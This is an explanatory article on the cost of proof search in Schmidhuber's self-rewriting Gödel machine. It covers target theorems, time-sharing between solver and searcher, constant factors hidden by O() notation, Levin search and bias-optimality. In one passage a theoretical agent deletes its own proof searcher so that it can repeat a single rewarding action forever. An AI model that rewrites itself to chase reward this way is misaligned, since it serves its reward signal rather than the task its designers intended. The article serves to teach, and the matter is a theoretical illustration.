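# The cost of proof search in the Gödel machine, and bias-optimal search

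## What a Gödel machine is and what it spends computing time on

A Gödel machine is a computer program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, proposed the design in 2003. It is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to their own provability. The program starts with an ordinary method for doing its task, such as steering a robot or factorising integers. Alongside that method, it runs a second routine that searches for a proof that a specific change to the code would be useful.

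Finding such a proof takes computing time that the program could have spent on its task. If the search takes longer than the program has to run, the program never rewrites itself, and the guarantee that every rewrite is an improvement has no practical value. The search time depends mainly on the order in which the program tries candidate proofs, and on constant factors that the usual theory of algorithms ignores. It has not been measured. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, a later paper by Schmidhuber, acknowledged that practical implementations did not yet exist, and there is still no known case of a running machine proving a useful rewrite.

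### The parts of the machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the design for an abstract computer that works in discrete steps, numbered from 1 to T, the end of its life. In *Gödel Machine*, a lecture text published by Serious Science, Schmidhuber points out that any ordinary computer becomes a Gödel machine when loaded with the right software, and that it still can't compute anything an ordinary computer couldn't.

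The machine's storage is one long bit string, s. Some of these bits hold a clock, the inputs from the environment and the machine's outputs. Others hold the program p, which initially consists of a solver and a proof searcher. The *solver* (e in Schmidhuber's notation) acts on the environment or works on the tasks. It can be any existing method, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts its behaviour according to rewards, and Schmidhuber expects it to be suboptimal. The *proof searcher* looks for proofs that a rewrite is useful. It has a working area in storage for the proof in progress, scratch calculations and a candidate program called *switchprog*, which would carry out the rewrite if run. Switchprog may overwrite everything except the parts that the hardware reserves for itself, such as the clock and the inputs. A rewrite may therefore speed up the proof searcher, reorder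 its work or delete it.

The *utility function* determines what counts as an improvement. Schmidhuber's standard example is

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(τ) is the reward at step τ, Env is the state of the environment, and E_μ is the expected value under μ. The machine may know only in part the distribution μ, which gives the probabilities of the environment's responses. Utility is the total reward the machine can expect between now and the end of its life, given its current state and that of the environment.

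This formula has no separate term for computing time, but the sum stops at T, and a step used for proof search is lost whether or not the search succeeds. A designer can also make the reward depend more strongly on computing time. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the task is to prove or refute Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the reward is 1/t, where t is the time the machine takes to produce and verify its first proof.

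To prove anything about its own future, the machine also needs *axioms*, statements that it accepts without proof and that the designer stores in p. Schmidhuber lists six kinds, which cover the behaviour of the hardware from one step to the next, the rewards and costs of inputs, outputs and computing steps, the possible responses of the environment, the standard rules of probability, arithmetic and string manipulation, the contents of storage at step 1, and the utility function. A reward axiom might state, for example, that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain pair of input bits reads 11. The contents of storage at step 1 include the initial program itself, so the program must contain its own description. Schmidhuber explains that this is possible in the same way that a program can print its own text.

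### From the start of a search to a rewrite

The proof searcher tests *proof techniques*, which are programs that output a proof, rather than writing out proofs one by one. Each test starts with an empty working area and gives the technique a limited number of steps. While it runs, the technique can call six special instructions. One appends an axiom to the proof. Another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines and appends the result. If the rule does not fit those lines, the test ends, so an invalid line never gets into the proof. The technique can also delete lines to free storage, and it can copy part of its scratch work into switchprog, so the same technique writes both the candidate rewrite and the argument for it.

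Another instruction reads part of storage and turns the contents into a theorem, since running a program and looking at the result is sometimes quicker than deducing it. The reading also takes time. In Schmidhuber's illustration, the machine calls this instruction at step 7,770,000 and obtains a theorem about its storage 5,555 steps later, at step 7,775,555.

The last of the six instructions, check(), tests whether the proof has arrived at the *target theorem*, which states that running switchprog at a given time t₁ yields more utility than continuing with the present code. If it has not, the technique continues until it halts, makes an error or runs out of steps, after which the searcher undoes its effects and tries another. If it has, check() reads the clock, because the theorem applies only to t₁, and exits without switching if the proof has come too late. Otherwise, check() changes the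 switchbit from 0 to 1, waits until the clock has passed t₁ and transfers control to switchprog. Switchprog may leave the proof searcher unchanged and return control to it, so that it resumes looking for improvements, or it may replace the searcher altogether. Continuing with the present code would include continuing to search, so a proof of the target theorem also accounts for the rewrites that the machine might have found later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem depends on this.

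Over such a cycle, the machine spends steps on the solver, on the techniques, on undoing what the techniques did, and on the final check and wait. The techniques take the most steps, because the searcher may have to run a very large number of them before one ends in a target theorem.

### Checking a proof and finding one

A formal proof is a list of formulas in which each formula either is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule. The best-known rule, modus ponens, takes the formulas "A" and "if A then B" and yields "B". For example, if the axioms give "bit 7 of storage is 0 at step 1" and "if bit 7 is 0 at step 1, then it is 0 at step 2", the rule yields "bit 7 is 0 at step 2". With a similar axiom for the next step, it yields "bit 7 is 0 at step 3". A simple program can apply the rule without insight, by comparing formulas as strings of symbols.

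Hutter (2002) works out how long checking a proof takes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. For each formula, the checking program tests whether it is an axiom. If not, it searches the earlier lines for "if A then B", where B is the formula being checked, and then for A. This takes time proportional to the length l of the proof, and the number of formulas is at most proportional to l, so the whole check takes on the order of l² steps. With a constant factor of 1, a proof of a million bits would need a trillion steps, or about a quarter of an hour at a billion steps a second. The Gödel machine depends on checks being this fast. Schmidhuber (2009) remarks in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* that verifying a proof typically does not use up the rest of the machine's lifetime, whereas trying out a new behavior might.

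Finding a proof can take far longer than checking it, because a machine with no information about where to look can only go through the possibilities in order of length. Each added bit doubles the number of possible strings, since every existing string can continue with a 0 or a 1. Hutter accordingly puts the number of proofs of length l or less at under 2^(l+1). For l = 100, which is about as much storage as a dozen letters of ordinary text, that limit is roughly 2.5 × 10³⁰. At l² steps per candidate, or 10,000 steps here, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need some 800 million years to check that many candidates, and twice as long at 101 bits. Most strings are not valid proofs, and a sensible enumeration skips many of them, but the number of ways to continue a valid proof still multiplies with its length.

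Testing proof techniques reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Written out one step at a time, the proof that bit 7 is still 0 at step 1,000,000 takes more than a million lines, but a loop of a few instructions can generate it. A searcher that tries short programs first finds this proof early, while one that lists proofs by length would never reach it. The doubling now applies to the length of the program, so the search time depends heavily on whether a short program can generate a proof of the target theorem.

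A recent case from mathematics shows the gap between finding a proof and checking it at a large scale. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the help of Claude, the company's language model, in about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof consists of roughly 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks every inference. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit which develops Lean declared its full confidence in the proof one day after the announcement. In six weeks, blind enumeration would hardly get through the first lines of such a proof. The search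 drew on prior knowledge of promising steps, from both the mathematician and the model. A Gödel machine's proof searcher has such knowledge only if the designer supplies it, either as extra axioms or as a *bias*, a probability distribution over candidate programs that determines how much search time each one gets.

### What O() notation leaves out

Theorems about search methods usually use O() notation, which describes how running time grows with problem size n and ignores constant factors. A method runs in O(n²) if, for some constant c and all large n, it takes at most c·n² steps. This holds whether c is 3 or 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A method is *asymptotically optimal* (O()-optimal, in Schmidhuber's papers) if it is as fast as the best method up to constants that do not depend on problem size. These constants may multiply the running time or add to it.

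Suppose method A takes n² steps and method B takes 10¹² × n steps. In O() notation, B is faster because n grows more slowly than n². On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the running times are as follows.

| Problem size n | Method A (n² steps) | Method B (10¹² × n steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 seconds | 12 days |
| 1 million | 17 minutes | 32 years |
| 1 billion | 32 years | 32,000 years |
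| 1,000 billion | 32 million years | 32 million years |

B matches A's speed only on problems that would take both methods 32 million years, so A is the better choice for any problem that someone could hope to finish.

Real algorithms behave like this too. In *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, Harvey and van der Hoeven (2021) gave a method for multiplying two n-bit integers whose running time grows more slowly than that of the methods in common use. According to the blog post *integer multiplication in nlogn time* (2019), the estimates in their proof apply only once n reaches 2 to the power 1729¹², an exponent of 39 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe is around 2 to the power 266. This threshold comes from the proof, and a tuned version of the method might be faster than the common ones at much smaller sizes, but the post calls the method as it stands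 impractical. Hutter avoids O-notation where he can because it "can be severely misleading". For example, a method that takes 10⁴² steps on every input is O(1), as is a method that takes one step.

Schmidhuber wanted the Gödel machine to take such constants into account. He puts the slowdown factors in earlier universal methods at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but gives no derivation. A machine with a lifetime of 10²⁰ steps has zero utility if its solver needs 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps of preparation before it collects any reward, even if the solver is asymptotically optimal. A rewrite that cut the preparation to 10¹⁰ steps would leave nearly the whole lifetime for collecting reward, and the solver's O() class need not change. Such a rewrite would raise the machine's utility, so the machine has reason to look for proofs that it can shrink its own constants, including those of its proof searcher. Schmidhuber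 requires the speed-up to be provably useful. He also grants that a machine with limited resources gains nothing from improvements it cannot prove within its limits of time and space. This second condition is harder to meet, because the original searcher has to find the first such proof with all its constants intact.

The design builds on three earlier constructions. *Levin search*, published by Leonid Levin in 1973, runs all candidate programs in parallel and gives each a share of the time equal to its probability. *HSEARCH*, Schmidhuber's name for Hutter's 2002 algorithm, goes through proofs in order of length to find programs that provably solve the problem within a known time. Meanwhile, it runs the program with the best time bound found so far. *OOPS*, the optimal ordered problem solver, extends Levin search to a sequence of problems by reusing programs that solved earlier ones. Schmidhuber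 suggests BIOPS, or bias-optimal proof search, as the Gödel machine's first proof searcher. It applies Levin search to proof techniques.

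## Dividing time between acting and searching for proofs

The solver and the proof searcher share one processor. The solver pauses while the searcher tests proof techniques, but the environment may keep changing. The program therefore needs a rule for when each one runs. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, worked on building a Gödel machine. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he describes this rule as a separate component. His version has a Solver, a Searcher and a Scheduler, which divides time between the other two. The Searcher can read and rewrite the code of all three.

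A scheduler sets the share of steps that the solver and the searcher each receive, and how long each runs without interruption. The searcher gets a tenth of the time if the solver runs for 9,000 steps and the searcher for 1,000, or if they run for nine billion and one billion. But at a billion steps a second, the longer turns would leave a robot without control for a full second out of every ten. Short turns are technically possible. Steunebrink told MIRI that his virtual machine, Sleight, can interrupt a running program at about 50 million points a second on an average desktop computer.

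The searcher's share of the time is harder to choose. In Schmidhuber's design, the initial program gives the solver a fixed fraction of the time and the searcher the rest, but he doesn't say what the fraction should be. He lists changing this ratio among the simplest rewrites the machine might make, since the searcher itself can stay the same. The machine must still prove that the change is useful before making it, and the searcher has to find that proof under the original ratio. Cutting the searcher's share from 10% to 5% would give the solver 95 steps in every hundred instead of 90, but any later rewrite would take twice as long to find, so the proof has to account for both effects.

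### The target theorem in symbols

The target theorem, which a proof technique has to reach, has this form:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁)]

Here s(t₁) and Env(t₁) are the machine's storage and the environment at time t₁. The sign ⊕ means that one bit of storage, the switchbit, is set to the value in the brackets, whatever its actual value. The two sides therefore differ only in this bit, which determines whether switchprog takes over (1) or the present program continues (0). The technique does not have to calculate either utility, as long as it can show which is larger.

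The time t₁ has to lie in the future because the machine keeps changing while the technique runs. Finishing the proof, recognising it as a target theorem and setting the bit all take steps. A theorem about the moment the technique started would therefore describe a state the machine is no longer in. Schmidhuber, in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, gives these delays as the reason for including t₁.

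Suppose that a technique starts at step 1,000,000 and that the proof and the check together need 45,000 steps. If the searcher receives a tenth of the processor's time, they take 450,000 steps on the clock and finish at step 1,450,000. A theorem for t₁ = 1,400,000 would come too late, and the machine would discard it. A theorem for t₁ = 1,500,000 would be ready with 50,000 steps to spare. A theorem for t₁ = 3,000,000 would also be valid, but it would leave the old code in control for 1.5 million steps longer than the theorem for t₁ = 1,500,000. A good technique therefore has to predict its own running time fairly closely, taking the Scheduler into account.

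### Why the first proved rewrite is not a greedy choice

The target theorem mentions only one candidate, the current switchprog, and the machine accepts the first candidate that beats its present code. Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* rules out the possibility that the machine thereby settles for a small improvement and misses a larger one. If the utility function can be written formally and the axioms are consistent, starting a switchprog that the machine has proved useful has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one.

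Schmidhuber's proof relies on the fact that the searcher keeps running if the switchbit stays at 0. The utility of not switching therefore already includes the reward from every switchprog that the searcher would find and run later. If waiting for one of these were at least as good as switching now, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it from consistent axioms.

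For example, a machine might have a million steps left and a solver that earns one unit of reward per step, ignoring the time that the search takes from the solver. If the machine continues, the searcher will find a rewrite after 100,000 steps that raises the reward to two units per step, so waiting is worth 100,000 + 2 × 900,000 = 1.9 million units. If the current switchprog would raise the reward to 1.1 units per step but delete the searcher, it would bring in 1.1 million units. That is more than the present solver could earn alone but far less than waiting would bring, so the switchprog's target theorem is false. If the same switchprog leaves the searcher running, the total becomes 110,000 + 1,800,000 = 1.91 million units, and the target theorem is true because the small improvement doesn't block the larger one.

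The same reasoning covers rewrites of the searcher and the Scheduler. A switchprog determines how the machine searches from then on, so any proof that the switchprog is useful has to account for its effect on all later rewrites. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all "meta-levels" into one. The machine needs no second scheduler to decide how much time to spend improving the first.

A rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to the machine's axioms and its proof searcher. Consistent axioms can still be wrong. If an axiom says an action earns a reward of 3 when the environment gives none, the machine may correctly derive a rewrite that makes it worse off. If the searcher would find nothing else in the machine's lifetime, it adds nothing to the value of waiting, so even a rewrite that raises the reward by one part in a million would count as globally optimal. With a better searcher,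 a rewrite must meet a higher standard, because waiting for further results is worth more.

Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. The machine then rewrites itself as soon as it has proved that switching is at least as good as waiting. This version allows rewrites that gain nothing, such as swapping two instructions whose order doesn't matter, provided that the delay they cause doesn't reduce the reward.

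### The cost of the search so far

Both sides of the target theorem include only reward from t₁ onwards. The steps already used for searching appear on neither side, because switching cannot recover them. This is the right comparison for deciding what to do at t₁, but it cannot show that the machine has done better than one with the same solver and no searcher.

A simple model shows how large the difference can be. It is only an illustration and does not come from Schmidhuber's papers. Suppose that the solver earns one unit of reward for each step it runs, and that the machine lives for T steps. The searcher receives a share a of all steps and needs C steps of its own to find a proof, so the proof arrives at time C/a. The rewrite multiplies the reward per step by g and ends the search. Before the rewrite, the solver earns (1−a) × C/a. Afterwards, the machine earns g × (T − C/a). A machine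 without a searcher would earn T, so searching pays only if

(1−a) × C/a + g × (T − C/a) > T

which simplifies to

(g−1)(T − C/a) > C.

The left side is the extra reward after the rewrite, and the right side is the reward that the solver missed during the search.

Suppose a machine has a lifetime of T = 10¹⁵ steps, about twelve days at a billion steps a second, with a search share of a = 0.1 and a rewrite that doubles the reward, so that g = 2. Searching increases its total reward only if C is below about 9.1 × 10¹³ steps. If C is slightly higher, at 9.5 × 10¹³, the proof arrives after 95% of the machine's life. The rewrite still doubles the reward for the remaining 5 × 10¹³ steps, so the target theorem can be true and the switch globally optimal. But over its whole life the machine earns 9.55 × 10¹⁴ units, 4.5% less than if it had never searched.

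A more powerful rewrite hardly raises this limit. However large g is, the searcher must find the proof before the machine's lifetime ends, so C must stay below aT, which is 10¹⁴ steps here. Even at one step per candidate, a blind search of 9.1 × 10¹³ steps would cover only the bit strings of up to about 45 bits. The machine can benefit only if its searcher reaches a suitable proof early.

A larger search share allows longer searches but loses more reward if they fail. The table compares three shares for the same lifetime and the same doubling of reward. Its last two columns give the total reward relative to a machine without a searcher.

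| Search share a | Largest C that pays | Result if C = 5 × 10¹³ | Result if no proof arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 × 10¹² | 1% less | 1% less |
| 10% | 9.1 × 10¹³ | 45% more | 10% less |
| 50% | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 85% more | 50% less |

With a share of 1%, the machine's lifetime ends before it can complete a search of 5 × 10¹³ steps. If the designer knew that C was 5 × 10¹³, the best plan in this model would be to search full-time at the start and then stop, but the designer doesn't know C when writing the initial program. Suppose that a proof takes 5 × 10¹³ steps with probability q and is otherwise out of reach. On average, a 10% share is then worthwhile if q is above about 18%, and a 50% share if q is above about 37%. No one has measured q for a Gödel machine, so the designer has to guess when choosing the first split.

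The designer can limit the loss by programming the Scheduler to stop the search after a fixed number of steps. With a limit of 5 × 10¹³ search steps, a failed search loses 5% of the reward instead of 10%. The limit carries its own risk, because the next technique might have succeeded. Schmidhuber expects the initial searcher's limitations to matter less once the machine has made a useful rewrite "after some initial fraction" of its lifetime. In the model, this fraction is C/(aT), but he doesn't estimate its size.

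The target theorem does include the time spent carrying out a rewrite, since this falls after t₁. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a lifetime of 100 years proves that it should spend 10 years building faster hardware for itself. If it earned nothing during those years, it would have to earn about 1.11 times as much per year in the remaining 90 to match what it would have earned without the new hardware. The proof has to account for the ten years of construction, but not for the time the machine took to find the proof, even if that was also ten years.

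The model treats every solver step as equally valuable, which is often unrealistic. One of Schmidhuber's example tasks is to find a short round trip through a large network, with a single reward at time T that depends on the best route found. If the solver has stopped finding better routes, giving its steps to the searcher sacrifices almost no reward. Another example is a robot that needs at least a litre of gasoline an hour and whose life ends if its tank runs dry or it falls off a cliff. Running the searcher at the wrong moment could end this robot's life. A designer might do better with a Scheduler that allows long searches only while the robot is parked beside a fuel depot.

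### Deadlines and deleting the searcher

Schmidhuber uses a trip to the supermarket to show how a limited rewrite could help under time pressure. It is 8:00 pm, the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The agent's goal is to maximise its future reward, which includes not going hungry. It has no time to plan the best route in detail, and if it doesn't leave soon it will have nothing to eat that night. If its present policy doesn't already include an evening shopping trip, a small change that sends it to the shop now is provably useful. The change can leave the details of the route and all of tomorrow's plans for later. Schmidhuber applies the relaxed target theorem here, and suggests that limited rewrites may often be easier to prove useful than complete ones.

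The deadline makes waiting less attractive, because a better plan that arrives at 8:40 is useless, but the deadline doesn't speed up the search. If 10% of the time goes to proof search, the searcher gets three minutes in the half hour before closing time, and less once the walk to the shop is subtracted. If it needs four minutes, the agent goes hungry, even though the proof exists and the rewrite is simple. A designer who expects such emergencies can put a shopping rule in the initial solver, where it needs no proof.

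The machine may also find that it should stop searching altogether. In Schmidhuber's example, the agent gets the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action as quickly as possible, forever, so the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. In the model above, deleting a searcher with a 10% share gives the solver all 100 of every 100 steps instead of 90, so the reward rises by about 11% even if the solver stays the same.

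The proof is comparatively easy in this environment because there is nothing better than the repeated action left to find. In a richer environment, the machine would have to prove that no later discovery could make up for the time spent on further searching. How hard such proofs are depends on the axioms and the task. The searcher's lack of success does not prove that the machine should delete it, so it may keep using its share of the time until the machine's life ends. Schmidhuber expects that in many cases the machine would keep searching for proofs, and would only speed up parts of the searcher or change the order in which it generates proofs.

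### The value of computation

In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied the related question of when an agent should think further and when it should act. They treated a computation as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks. The *value of computation* is the expected utility of the action the agent would choose after the computation, including any loss from the delay, minus the utility of immediately taking the action that looks best now. Suppose that ten more seconds of thought would give a chess program a 20% chance of finding a move worth 5 points more, but would lose half a point through the delay. The value of the computation is 0.2 × 5 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, so the program should keep thinking.

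Russell and Wefald's method estimates what a computation will yield before running it, whereas the Gödel machine's target theorem requires a proof, which is available only after a successful search. Both consider the value of searching further, which the theorem includes on its "do not switch" side, but the Gödel machine makes that comparison only for a particular candidate rewrite. Russell and Wefald's method can also stop a search that has produced nothing.

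Estimating the value of a computation also takes time, and an agent could ask whether the estimate itself was worth making. Russell and Wefald kept the estimates quick by considering one computation at a time, as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. An agent that follows this rule can stop too early, for instance when two computations would be useful together but neither is useful alone. The global optimality theorem rules out this mistake, but only for rewrites that have been proved useful.

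A designer could still use such estimates in the initial Scheduler, which needs no proof. In the model above, each search step forgoes one unit of reward, and a successful search gains (g−1) units for every remaining step. With g = 2, a search step is worth taking if its chance of completing the proof is better than one in 10¹⁵ when 10¹⁵ steps remain, or one in 10¹² when 10¹² remain. A Scheduler that followed this rule would tend to search most at the beginning and stop searching once too little time remained for a rewrite to make up for the reward lost by searching. It would need an estimate of the searcher's chance of success at each step, which depends on the order in which the searcher tries its proof techniques.

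## Levin search and bias-optimality

A search that tries candidate programs one after another needs a rule for when to stop each one. Without a time limit, a program that loops forever blocks all the remaining candidates, and no general method can tell in advance which programs will halt. But a fixed limit on steps may stop the right program before it finishes. Levin search avoids this choice by keeping all the candidates running, each with its own share of the time.

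Levin search is meant for problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 is enough to confirm that they are factors of 8,051. The search runs every program p on the problem, giving it a share 2^(−l(p)) of the processor's time, where l(p) is the length of p in bits. Since a program may output anything, the search checks each output and stops at the first one that passes.

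Suppose a 20-bit program finds the factors in a million steps, including the check. It receives about one in every million steps of the search, so it finishes after about 10¹² steps in total, or 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. Hutter states the general bound: if a program p of length l(p) solves the problem, the search takes at most 2^(l(p)) × t steps, where t is the running time of p plus the time to check its result. This holds for every program that solves the problem, so the one with the smallest product gives the tightest bound, even if nobody knows which program that is. The factor 2^(l(p)) does not depend on the size of the input, so Levin search is asymptotically optimal. If the problem has no solution, the search never ends.

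Levin (1973), in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, stated that such an optimal method exists but did not describe it. The two-page paper deals mainly with six search problems to which all others can be reduced. Trakhtenbrot (1984), in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, recalls that he and his colleagues in Novosibirsk never learned what Levin's algorithm was, and that one of them, Sazonov, later published his own. Levin writes in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found the idea of an optimal search too abstract and advised him to publish the reductions instead. In 1972 Levin got into trouble with the Soviet authorities, and friends urged him to publish everything while he still could, so he included the optimal search as well. Schmidhuber writes in *The New AI* only that the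 version now in use "may be" the one Levin had in mind.

### The phase version

A processor cannot start infinitely many programs at once, so the usual version works in phases. In phase i = 1, 2, 3, …, it does the following:

1. Give each program p a budget of 2^i × P(p) steps, where P(p) is its probability, and skip any program whose budget is less than one step.
2. Run each remaining program from the beginning until it halts, makes an error or uses up its budget. Checking the output counts towards the budget.
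3. Stop if an output passes the check. Otherwise, undo the programs' changes to storage and start phase i + 1.

With P(p) = 2^(−l(p)), each program's budget is proportional to its share in the parallel version. The budgets in the first four phases are as follows.

| Probability of the program | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
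| 1/4 | skipped | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
| 1/8 | skipped | skipped | 1 step | 2 steps |
| 1/16 | skipped | skipped | skipped | 1 step |

Suppose that a program of probability P solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It succeeds at the latest in the first phase i for which 2^i × P is at least t. The budget in the phase before was too small, so 2^(i−1) < t/P, and therefore 2^i < 2t/P. Phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total, because the probabilities of all the programs add up to at most 1. Together, the phases up to and including i take at most 2 + 4 + … + 2^i steps, which is less than 2 × 2^i. This gives

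total search time < 2 × 2^i < 4t/P.

One factor of 2 covers the repetition of earlier phases, and the other is there because the final budget may be almost twice what the program requires. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* counts only one factor of 2, for the doubling of the time limit, which is correct if the final budget exactly matches the steps required. The 20-bit factoring program above succeeds in phase 40, where its budget is 1,048,576 steps. All 40 phases together take at most 2.2 × 10¹² steps, or about 37 minutes instead of 17.

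The schedule also orders programs by their length plus the logarithm of their running time. Since p receives 2^(i−l(p)) steps in phase i, it succeeds once i reaches l(p) + log₂ t. A 10-bit program that needs 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program that needs 32 steps both succeed in phase 20. Levin describes his search as going through solutions in increasing order of this sum. Each extra bit delays success as much as a doubling of the running time, so a programming language that wastes bits makes the search much slower. The length of the solution matters only because writing it out takes time. Levin remarks that a short proof may therefore be much harder to find than a long one, if only a long program generates the short proof.

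### Self-delimiting programs

The derivation assumed that the probabilities add up to at most 1. Their sum would exceed 1 if every bit string were a program with probability 2^(−length). The two strings of length 1, with probability 1/2 each, would already need all the processor time. The four strings of length 2, with probability 1/4 each, would also need all of it, as would the strings of every other length.

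*Self-delimiting* programs solve this problem. The machine reads a program bit by bit while executing it, and the program ends where the machine stops reading. No program can be the beginning of another, because the machine would stop at the end of the shorter one and never read the rest. For example, 0, 10, 110 and 111 can be programs of the same machine, and their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. The string 01 cannot be a program of this machine, because 0 is one.

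The sum never exceeds 1, a result known as the Kraft inequality. If a fair coin toss determines each bit that the machine reads, the probability that the tosses produce exactly the program p is 2^(−l(p)). The same tosses cannot produce two different programs, because one would have to be the beginning of the other, so the probabilities of all the programs add up to at most 1. The sum can be less than 1 because the machine may go on reading forever.

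The designer can also make some choices more probable than others. In Schmidhuber's version, the machine selects whole instructions instead of bits, and the code executed so far can change the probabilities of the next instruction. In many programming languages, for instance, an opening bracket must follow the word "While". The bracket then has probability 1 and adds nothing to the search time, so even a long program can have a high probability.

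### SIMPLE and SEARCH

In their textbook on Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given object), Ming Li and Paul Vitányi call the phase version SEARCH. They also describe a variant called SIMPLE, which does without phases and program lengths. It takes the programs from a list p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Program p₁ runs at every second step, p₂ at every second step of those that remain, p₃ at every second step of those that still remain, and so forth. The order is

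1 2 1 3 1 2 1 4 1 2 1 3 1 2 1 5 …

Program p₃ runs at steps 4, 12, 20 and every eighth step after that. In general, p_k runs every 2^k-th step, so if it needs t steps, it finishes before step 2^k × t of the whole search. SIMPLE never restarts a program, but the slowdown doubles with each position in the list. For the thousandth program, it is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Hutter's bound for SEARCH grows at most with the square of the position, so the corresponding factor is about a million times a constant.

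Li and Vitányi suggest that SIMPLE therefore has the worse asymptotic behaviour as k grows. Hutter points out that it doesn't, because SEARCH is a program and so must appear in SIMPLE's list. If SEARCH is in position m, SIMPLE executes one step of it in every 2^m steps, and so is at most 2^m times slower than SEARCH, wherever the solving program is in the list. Since m is fixed, this factor disappears in O() notation. In practice the factor is large (if m were 1,000, it would again be 10³⁰¹), and Hutter recommends using SEARCH directly.

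### The definition of n-bias-optimality

Schmidhuber's definition of bias-optimality compares searchers without ignoring constants. It starts from a class R of problems and a set C of candidate solutions. For each problem r, the bias assigns a probability P(q | r) to every candidate q, and t(q, r) is the time needed to create q and test it on r. A searcher is *n-bias-optimal*, for some n ≥ 1, if for every total search time T > 0 it solves every problem r in R for which some candidate p in C satisfies

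t(p, r) ≤ P(p | r) × T / n.

If n = 1, the searcher is simply called bias-optimal.

A candidate with a probability of one in a million should get a millionth of the total time, and an n-bias-optimal searcher gives it at least 1/n of that share. For n = 4 and a total of 10¹² steps, such a searcher is certain to solve the problem if this candidate is a solution that takes at most 250,000 steps to create and test. Time spent running the candidate and time spent testing it both count towards t(p, r). The phase version is 4-bias-optimal, as the bound 4t/P shows.

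The same idea works with very few candidates. Schmidhuber describes a designer who cannot decide between two ways of searching possible plans. Depth-first search follows one line of possibilities as far as it goes before trying the next, while breadth-first search extends all lines together. Breadth-first search is often preferable but needs more memory, and moving data to disk can slow it by a factor of 10,000 or more. If the designer gives each method half the time, the search takes at most twice as long as the better method alone, plus some overhead for switching.

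Asymptotic optimality is a weaker guarantee than bias-optimality because it ignores constants. A searcher that waits 10⁴² steps before starting Levin search is still asymptotically optimal, but it is n-bias-optimal only for a very large n. A 4-bias-optimal searcher has to meet its guarantee at every T, including small ones.

The number n measures how closely a searcher follows its bias, even if the bias is bad. SIMPLE is an extreme case. Suppose the bias gives p_k probability 2^(−k). SIMPLE then finishes p_k within t/P steps, so it is fully bias-optimal (n = 1) with respect to this bias if switching between programs takes no time. The phase version only reaches n = 4, but with a bias based on program length it would find the thousandth program sooner by a factor of roughly 10²⁹⁵, ignoring the constant in Hutter's bound.

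No bias is good for every problem. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) shows that a bias towards one target is necessarily a bias against others, and that a search without bias does no better than random sampling. In Levin search, this trade-off arises because the programs' probabilities can sum to at most 1. If a designer raises one program's probability from nearly zero to 1/2, the rest must share the other half, and their time bounds roughly double. This increase is acceptable if the favoured program often succeeds. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about older theorems of this kind, which assume that all problems are equally likely. The problems people want to solve usually have regularities that a suitable bias can exploit.

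When the bias fits a problem badly, the guarantee has no practical value. If the most probable program that solves it has probability 2^(−500), the bound is 4t × 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. Schmidhuber quotes Levin as saying, "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." The definition allows any bias, including one learned from earlier problems, but gives no method for choosing one.

### A search for simple neural networks

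In *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), Schmidhuber applied a variant of Levin search to neural networks. A neural network computes its output from its inputs using adjustable numbers called weights. The usual way to set the weights is gradient descent, which changes them in small steps to reduce the errors on training examples. Schmidhuber instead searched for short programs that print the weights.

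Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020), in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain the set-up and repeat two of the experiments. In one, a network with 100 binary inputs outputs their weighted sum, and the task is to count how many inputs are 1. The network is right for every input only if all 100 weights are 1, but the learner sees only three training examples. Many other sets of weights also fit those examples, so gradient descent is unlikely to find the right one.

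The programs in the search consist of numbers that stand for 13 basic instructions and their arguments. One program that solves the task is 1, 0, 2, 0. The first two numbers mean "output the contents of address 0", and the last two mean "jump to address 0". Address 0 holds the program's own first number, 1, so the program outputs a 1 and jumps back to the start. It repeats this until it has set all 100 weights, which takes 201 steps.

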